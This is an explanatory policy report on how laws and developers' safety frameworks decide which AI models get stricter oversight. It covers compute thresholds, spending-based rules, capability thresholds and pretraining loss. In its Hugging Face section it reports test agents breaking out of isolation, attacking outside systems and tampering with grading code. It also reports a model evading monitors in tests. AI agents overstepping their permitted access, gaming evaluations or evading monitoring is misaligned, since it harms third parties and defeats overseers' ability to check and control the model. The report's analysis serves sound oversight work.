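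The heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, so a developer that fails either one escapes them. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product has almost no revenue, so it fails the revenue test. The law also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose sales jump from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer until 2028. This delay can last up to a year, and AI companies release several models in that time.

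Under SB 53, a covered company can have fewer duties for its best model than for an older one if it trained the best model with less compute than the threshold. Suppose a large developer releases a model of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in January and a better one of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in June. The January model makes the company a large frontier developer, so it must maintain its published framework, keep assessing the risks of using that model internally and report incidents that involve it. But nearly all the duties concern frontier models, and the June model isn't one. The company need not publish a transparency report for the June model, and the law encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving that model. Protection for employees who report a danger also depends on a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one arising from a frontier model.

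Developers can't avoid SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by splitting training into stages, because the law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, then 3 × 10²⁵ on one upgrade and 2 × 10²⁵ on another, passes the threshold with the second upgrade, at a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. But if a developer trains a new model on a larger model's answers, the larger model's compute probably doesn't count toward the new model's total, because the developer has not modified the larger model.

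Under the law, a company is a frontier developer only if it itself uses, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so a start-up that fine-tunes a published frontier model with a tiny fraction of that is exempt. The exemption covers many harmless businesses, but it also covers a start-up that removes the model's safeguards. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a lower threshold. They generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, but removing safeguards usually takes far less than that too.

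### A fixed line can catch too much and too little

Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year. At that rate, two years after a frontier model is trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run would use 16 times as much compute, but the law would still treat the older model as a frontier model. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can also afford to train models above a fixed threshold, so the number of covered models grows.

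By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of notable models, had identified more than 30 trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of such models by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models forecast to exceed it by the end of 2028 (90 per cent interval) |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 to 148 |

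The number of new models above a fixed threshold was forecast to grow each year. If the law instead covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, the median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year.

A long list of models is hard for a small agency to oversee. With 36 people for evaluations, the EU's AI Office would have three to nine models per evaluator at the end of 2028, though many of them would be obsolete by then. In their Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) worry that such a list would distract regulators from the most dangerous systems, and that governments have little technical expertise to spare.

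These counts may be too high. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so databases and forecasts rely on outside estimates. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. If the same is true of other companies' models, fewer models have crossed each threshold than the databases indicate.

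More importantly, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier. This is the best evidence so far that a compute threshold can miss leading models, because it comes from the developer and concerns several models from one of the field's strongest companies.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. California counts post-training too, so most of these models seem to fall below its threshold when compute is counted roughly as California counts it. It is unclear how Anthropic counted models that build on earlier ones. If a new Claude model began as an upgrade of an old one, SB 53 would add the compute of both.

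Anthropic did not say that all its models were below the threshold. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the post, thinks the statement is consistent with the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold, and guesses that some of the mid-sized Opus models were below it. If so, Anthropic is a large frontier developer because of Fable, but most of the law's duties don't apply to those Opus models, just as they don't apply to the June model above.

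The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may well have caught the many Anthropic models that the company said used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. A model that used a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP would still be at twice the EU's threshold. Without figures for each model, nobody outside the company can say how many fall below it.

Efficiency gains also mean that a capability which needs a covered training run today may not need one next year. Vladimir_Nesov guesses that the first version of Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods which became available later in 2026 do the work of about three times as much compute. A developer with those methods could then match it with

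3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 = 10²⁶ FLOP,

which is exactly at California's line, since the law covers only models that exceed it. Both numbers are guesses, but the calculation shows how little it takes. If efficiency went on improving threefold a year, a capability that now needs 10²⁷ FLOP would drop below the line in about two years and one month.

Anthropic's disclosure shows that capable models can fall below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. According to backslashN, this is bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters, because a developer could do dangerous work on a cluster too small to monitor. Vladimir_Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which may still be more than a small cluster can supply. The same question applies to domestic law, because some of the capable models below the threshold may not be dangerous enough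 to belong in the upper tier.

A fixed compute threshold can catch weak models and miss strong ones at the same time, because compute measures the resources used in training, not the capability of the resulting model. An inefficient developer can use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a mediocre model and become subject to every duty, while a more efficient one can train a leading model with half the threshold amount. Changing the threshold cannot correct both errors. If California lowered its threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP to catch the efficient developers, it would also catch many more mediocre models.

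### Capability from outside the training run

Some of what a model can do now depends on how much computing it gets after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan date this change to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did better on many tasks the longer it had to think, whereas many people had expected OpenAI's next advance to come from a much larger training run. o1 was particularly strong in mathematics and code, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at both. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below a 10²⁶ threshold.

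Computing used to run a finished model is called inference compute. Repeated attempts are the simplest way to use it. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of finding a working way into a computer system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In a hundred attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87 per cent.

A model's training compute is the same whether the user pays for one attempt or a hundred. Assuming that the attempts are independent overstates the gain from repeating them, since a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason. But repeated attempts suit hacking because the attacker can tell at once whether one worked and discard the failures.

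Counting inference compute as well would work badly because the total would mostly measure a model's popularity. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) needs about 200 billion operations per token, so it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after 500 trillion tokens. A popular homework helper could reach that total, while a hacking model with one customer might never come close. A better measure would be the most compute that a user can spend on a single task, but users might get around a limit on that by dividing a task into parts or running a published model on other machines.

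Developers also add capability through scaffolding, Ball and Ramakrishnan's term for the software that connects models to one another and to other tools. A model that can only write code becomes more dangerous when a program around it runs the code, returns the error messages and prompts it to try again. Scaffolding takes almost no training compute, and a customer can build it long after the developer has filed its paperwork.

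### What belongs in the count

Even within training, a single figure for compute conceals several choices. Post-training once took about 1 per cent of the total, but by mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, observers put its share at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to grow. They list questions that a compute law has to answer:

- Does the compute used to generate artificial training data count?
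- If a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the developer count the repeated part twice?
- Does a failed experiment count if it added nothing to the model?
- If a model goes on learning while customers use it, when does training end?

EU and California law treat the compute used to generate synthetic data differently. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes it in a model's training total. California's SB 53 mentions the original training run and later modifications, but not synthetic data. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ to generate its data, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ by the EU method. On a narrow reading of SB 53, it is 7 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold of 10²⁶. States that copied this threshold could still disagree about which models exceed it.

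Compute thresholds are harder to apply when AI does the research. Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient way to train, and its developer uses the discovery to build a successor with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should inherit the first model's covered status, and what the answer should be if human researchers did half the work. A rule that counted all the compute behind the discovery would be nearly impossible to administer. If the rule leaves that compute out, the count becomes a worse measure of a model's capability as AI gets better at AI research.

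### Whether developers stay below the line on purpose

Open questions about the count let developers choose answers that favour them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to have an incentive to keep models just under a threshold, and regulators to respond with investigations that are expensive for both sides and add little safety. They base this prediction on incentives and give no example of a developer keeping a model under a threshold in this way.

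Anthropic's disclosure is weak evidence of bunching. Many Claude models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas a company avoiding the law would aim to finish just under that line. Anthropic also had an ordinary reason to use less compute, which is expensive and needed for other work. And if one of its models did exceed the line, SB 53 would still apply to the company even if it kept the others below. It would have avoided only the duties that attach to each new model, most of which involve publishing things that large developers often publish anyway.

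The incentive to stay below the threshold may be stronger in Illinois, where crossing it would mean an audit. It would also grow in California if the state imposed heavier duties without changing the threshold.

Bunching would probably not be visible in public data even if it were happening. An outside estimate that could be off by a factor of two in either direction cannot distinguish a model trained with 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP from one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶, so the excess of models just below the threshold and the shortage just above it would blur together. A regulator with accurate figures for every large training run, including those below the threshold, could look for the pattern, but it would have only a few dozen models to examine.

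### The case for keeping compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows before training starts whether the rules will cover its model. A regulator notified at that point can arrange an evaluation in time.

A compute threshold also exempts small developers without anyone having to examine them. On the A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's example, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 89 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $1.50 an hour, that is more than $130 million even if the chips always run at full speed, so a university department would not cross the threshold by accident. The price will fall, which is why SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, also required the training compute to cost at least $100 million.

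In its yearly review, the California Department of Technology has to prefer definitions that let developers know early whether they are covered, that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. Definitions based on compute let developers know early, and they are fairly simple to apply, provided the legislature settles what to count. They are hard for outsiders to verify, at least until regulators have their own means of checking the figures.

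Defenders of compute thresholds can also point out that critics have no better measure of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that nobody has devised a better model-based proxy. They add that legislators cannot easily base a trigger directly on dangerous properties while researchers still dispute what those properties are and how to measure them. They conclude that the trigger should not be a property of the model.

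### Regulating the company

Their proposed law would apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute. In 2025 they counted roughly five to ten American firms at the frontier. US law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because those firms' risky products change too quickly for a statute to list. Ball has since worked in the White House and at OpenAI, which the law would cover.

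A company-based law would easily cover Anthropic's models, because it would apply to all of a developer's models regardless of how much compute each one took. It would also cover risks that don't come from any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the risk of a company failing to protect secret algorithms and of an insider sabotaging a safety system. The law could also apply during training, when a dangerous ability may emerge before there is a finished model to regulate.

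The following cases compare the approaches. The last column assumes a spending threshold of $1 billion a year, which is an invented figure.

| Developer and model | EU presumption | California's SB 53 | Rule based on AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory; new model of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after an earlier one of 3 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Company covered, new model outside most duties | Covered |
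| Laboratory with no revenue; spends $2bn a year; model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Lighter duties only | Covered |
| Start-up that spends $300m a year; model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Lighter duties if revenue is $500m or less | Missed |
| Small company; unusually capable model of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Missed unless the Commission designates it | Missed | Missed |

Spending is a better test than revenue here because it catches a well-funded lab that has not started selling anything. It is also harder for a developer to stay under a spending threshold than a compute threshold. Cutting one training run by a quarter may delay a developer by a few months, but it will soon fall behind if it cuts its whole research budget by a quarter every year. Companies could still limit their spending to avoid the rule, as banks slowed their growth when they approached a regulatory threshold. A company could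 also move work into a partner's accounts. SB 53 partly prevents this by combining the revenue of affiliates, but it would not include a business partner with no common owner.

The more serious objection is that companies that spend less may come to build dangerous models too. If a small company can reproduce last year's frontier model for a fraction of the cost, a rule based on spending misses that model for the same reason a rule based on compute does. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings for SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then need another law.

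Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to replace every other kind. A rule that applied when a developer exceeded either a compute threshold or a spending threshold would work better than one that required both. California's heavier duties apply only to a developer that exceeds both of the state's thresholds. If either were enough, the compute threshold would catch the start-up in the third row, and the spending threshold would catch the large laboratory's efficient model in the first row. The rule would also be more over-inclusive, since a company might spend heavily on AI without building anything dangerous. Legislators could limit that by counting only spending on general-purpose models.

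The small company in the last row would still not be covered. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations for the state to write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. A universal baseline would give the small company some duties and reduce the jump in duties at any higher threshold. But it would also bring back the fixed costs that tiers are meant to spare small firms, and according to SB 53's findings, the legislature wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. A short test for a few dangerous abilities might be cheap enough for every company, but a full audit would not be.

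## What AI developers did when models reached their own capability thresholds

Anthropic trained some of its leading models with less compute than California's threshold, but the company's own frontier safety framework, which uses capability thresholds, still covers them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both had models at or near their own capability thresholds.

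### How the three frameworks work

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) share a basic design. Each lists a few abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for those abilities and adds safeguards to the models that have them. Some safeguards protect a model's weights from theft, and others limit what users can do with the model or what it can do on its own.

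| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | Making chemical or biological weapons (two levels); sabotage by AI with wide access; automated research | Biology and chemistry; hacking; AI self-improvement (High and Critical levels for each) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Timing of assessments | Report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable model it releases | During development and before release | Before a new frontier model's first release, and again after a large enough gain in ability |
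| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | "The appropriate governance function" |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs strong security during development and usually needs safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. For hacking, a model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck for attackers, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

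Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" for each of its critical levels, to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. Experts then judge how close the model is, and may add safeguards, or move the alert threshold if the danger still looks distant. Google DeepMind recommends less strict security for a model that could help hackers than for one that could automate AI research, because it expects defenders to adapt to stolen hacking tools and thinks tighter security would slow innovation too much.

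Anthropic used to set a list of required controls for each level of capability, and it called the levels AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It still uses the name for its existing safeguards. ASL-3, for example, includes classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, vetting for users who need an exemption, and security against theft. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, so it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make that its model is safe. This lets developers adapt to surprises, but outsiders will find it harder to show that an argument was weak than to show that a company skipped a required control.

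In all three companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for the company that wants to use or sell it. OpenAI's leaders can reject the internal group's advice, though a committee of the board oversees them. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on other companies' models posing similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors, must approve the decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the framework's governance section thin. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve companies' policies and found conditions for halting development in only eight.

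### Safeguards without proof of danger

Tests can miss an ability, so a company may never be sure that a model is below a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic was unable to rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model.

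OpenAI took a similar approach. In June 2025 it announced extra precautions because its models were approaching the High level in biology. The next month it treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached that level, although it had no definitive evidence.

Activating safeguards as a precaution makes sense when the harm they might prevent far outweighs their drawbacks, but the safeguards have to be ready. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before it used them.

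The threshold for automated AI research was harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how the model might pursue harmful goals of its own and how the company had reduced that risk. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and so did much of what the upper tier required without having to settle whether the model belonged there.

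### Mythos for a few, Fable for everyone

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

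Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required this restriction, because none of its thresholds covers hacking. The company deserves credit for imposing it anyway. But a less careful company, or one more worried about a rival, could have released the same model to everyone without breaking a policy like this.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The earlier restricted release had lasted about two months, giving defenders time to look for flaws before most attackers had a comparable tool. Restricting access also let Anthropic set oversight by user as well as by model, which a single release threshold cannot do.

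### The break-in at Hugging Face

A model can do harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. According to an OpenAI account quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, five agents also reached the company's research computers, where they interfered with the evaluation by changing its settings and retrieving private grading code.

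OpenAI had an internal measurement gap because it monitored only some of its models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company explains that it had concentrated on the uses it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that, according to the chief scientist, nobody was monitoring this model because the company had underestimated it.

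OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using for its public products at the time, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that they would have prevented the break-in. Customers therefore had a safer version than the company's own researchers. This happens because evaluators often remove safeguards to find out everything a model can do. But they have to run the test before they know the result, so safeguards that depend on the result come too late to protect the test.

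The developers' frameworks cover internal use of models unevenly. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. For models that could automate AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, but not for further development. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for hacking. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but its staff may have been using the model for some time before that decision.

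After the break-in, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. In November the company set out its safeguards for research, internal use and release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

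### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's next model, Astra, had no part in the break-in, but it soon became the first model that the company rated Critical.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Released the first model it treated as High for hacking |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
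| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level |
| 3 September | Released Astra to the public |

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security requirements and a pause for any work on Astra that did not yet meet them. But some training continued, and on 18 August a significant number of other jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems.

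This may well have complied with the framework, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the standards, and OpenAI writes those standards. A developer that has prepared its standards in advance might not have to halt at all. That gives developers a good reason to prepare, but it makes the rule much weaker than it sounds. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may still have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, which is different from slowing its development.

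The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had known about. In work led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

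Before releasing Astra, OpenAI limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and trained it to refuse more requests. In tests that included attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Because some forbidden requests still got past the model's own refusals, OpenAI also relies on separate classifiers and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop ordinary users' tasks, even tasks unrelated to security.

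OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face test, including a tempting way to cheat. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But Astra is also harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it controls its written reasoning better than Sol does, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI had seen such evasion mostly when it asked for it, and Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall. Still, monitoring a model's reasoning may become less useful as the model becomes capable enough to need that safeguard.

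### Thresholds that companies rewrote

Companies can also change a threshold or a promise as their models approach it. In April 2025, when OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a risk of severe harm, it dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracked. It said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this unconvincing, arguing that persuasion may need a response from society as a whole, but that this does not excuse OpenAI from tracking it. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for manipulation, though it calls the threshold exploratory.

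The same version let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to internal use, but concluded that the framework "isn’t much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked. The critic was also moderately worried about the hacking thresholds, which Astra tested sixteen months later.

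Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under that standard. The new version no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill and access to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons advice came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that a few employees added little to that danger. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing several months earlier, when the company did not have to meet the standard so soon.

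Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) changed much more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company dropped this unconditional promise because a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the lead to careless ones, though it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In Kaplow's model of exemptions, activity also moves to the firms with the lightest duties.

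Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace scarce weapons experts, the policy recommends that the industry use protections that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of request.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it would use that lead to make the case that its model is safe. It would also delay in a race where all its competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race against even one careless competitor, which is probably the case that matters most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but nobody could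 hold it to that. The company concludes that the best solution is outside governance of all relevant developers.

Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February. The threshold is now met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that AI must raise the pace above what it used to be. Suppose progress was once equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing each year, and would have slowed to threefold without AI tools, but they keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but the threshold is not met because progress would have to reach 81-fold (9 × 9) a year.

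Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach in July, only four months before announcing that it might soon meet it. The announcement is some evidence that the company was not trying to escape its duties. But Anthropic admits in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and if the company keeps redefining the threshold, it will struggle to persuade outsiders that it has not crossed it.

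Some revisions have made frameworks stricter. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels below some of its critical ones, so that models capable of significant but less than severe harm get proportionate safeguards. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework to cover training better. By late September it had argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It was still working on the new rules, so it had released its first Critical model under the old ones.

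### How far models improve while safeguards catch up

The size of a timing gap depends on how much models improve between tests, and then on how much they improve while engineers build the safeguards. Kinniment and colleagues provide a rough way to estimate this. In November 2026 they reported that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. After *m* months at that pace, the horizon has grown by a factor of

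2<sup>*m*/3.6</sup>.

| Delay | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 30 days, Anthropic's limit for reporting on a riskier internal model | 1.2 times |
| 3 months between tests | 1.8 times |
| 6 months between tests | 3.2 times |
| 9 months to build safeguards | 5.7 times |
| 15 months, if the work starts only after a test six months away | 18 times |

Nine months is a plausible assumption, since Anthropic needed at least seven to turn its plans for ASL-3 into working protections. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first warning about the model, but it was adding to safeguards it had been strengthening since February. OpenAI also went from its first High model for hacking to a possible Critical one in only six months, so a nine-month project begun in February would have finished three months late.

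Suppose a model can handle 8-hour tasks today, and a serious attack would take a skilled person 30 hours. At the next test, in six months, the model can handle tasks of about 25 hours, which looks safe. Less than a month later, it can handle 30-hour tasks. Safeguards started today would be ready about two months too late, and those started after the next test would be eight months late.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late and finding that the schedule rushed its testers. By the same formula, six months may now be too long. METR estimated the doubling time for 2019 to early 2025 at about seven months. At that pace, six months allowed 1.8-fold growth, which now takes three months. To keep the margin Anthropic chose in 2024, a developer would now have to test twice as often, unless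 it could make its tests quicker without making them worse.

The formula shows how quickly a test result goes out of date, but not when a model becomes dangerous, because time horizon is only a rough measure of danger. METR measures it largely on software tasks, so it may track hacking ability fairly well, but making a biological weapon also takes materials and laboratory work. The 50 per cent success rate it uses is also arbitrary. An attacker who can keep trying may do well with a model that succeeds a tenth of the time, while one who must avoid detection needs far more reliability. Danger does not necessarily grow in proportion to time horizon, since a threefold rise may make no difference to one threat and remove the last obstacle to another.

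### The EU code's tiers and forecasts

A developer that can predict when a model will reach a threshold can start on the safeguards early. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to make such forecasts. The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show compliance with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed.

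Signatories to the code must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond anything the company's models have reached. The company describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the company has to explain its assumptions. The code also covers the period before release, since a signatory may keep developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

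In the example of the 30-hour attack, a forecast would have shown the company the problem at once. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the model reaches the next tier in about seven months, so a nine-month project should have started two months ago. If it doubles only every five months, the company has nine and a half months, barely enough. The forecast is therefore most useful for setting a deadline to start work, and a cautious company would base that deadline on the earlier end of its forecast range.

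Developers may not be able to forecast reliably when a model will reach the next tier. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra overnight, after a few days of surprising results. Each company also writes its own tiers, so a company that sets its next tier very high can honestly forecast that its models are years from reaching it.

The code requires companies to name the people responsible for these judgements. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report for the European Commission, separates four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. Google DeepMind's unnamed "governance function" would be hard to match to any of them, though the company may have named people in other documents. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic both keep separate frameworks for their legal duties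 and say their voluntary policies go beyond those duties in some respects. A regulator may be able to enforce the legal framework, but the public still depends largely on the company to keep promises that appear only in the voluntary policy.

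## Proposed capability measures to supplement or replace training compute

Each company writes its own capability thresholds and can rewrite them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which they all already measure. Anthropic's Kaplan objected less than two weeks later. The AI Futures Project, a research group, had proposed quite different limits in August.

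### How well a model predicts text

Before a language model learns to follow instructions, it learns to predict text. The text comes in tokens, and at each point the model gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining loss is the average, over text the model has not seen, of the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>) ÷ *n*.

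Suppose a model assigned a probability of 80 per cent to one token that appeared and 20 per cent to the next. Its losses on them are 0.22 and 1.61, which average 0.92, the same as if it had assigned 40 per cent to each. Researchers also call the average loss log-perplexity.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from this stage of training, and that the other techniques mainly make use of those abilities. Some text is hard to predict without understanding it. Knowing what a program is for helps in guessing its next line, and following a proof helps in guessing its last line.

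According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. Small changes in loss can therefore go with large changes in ability, but regulators cannot tell from the loss which abilities to expect.

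Loss has a big advantage over compute because it would register the kind of efficiency gain that let Anthropic train leading models below California's threshold. A developer that finds a better training method gets a lower loss from the same compute. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers loss for this reason. Regulators could also measure a new model's loss directly, so they would not need to decide whether the model inherits its status from an AI that helped to design it.

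### Pachocki's shared limits

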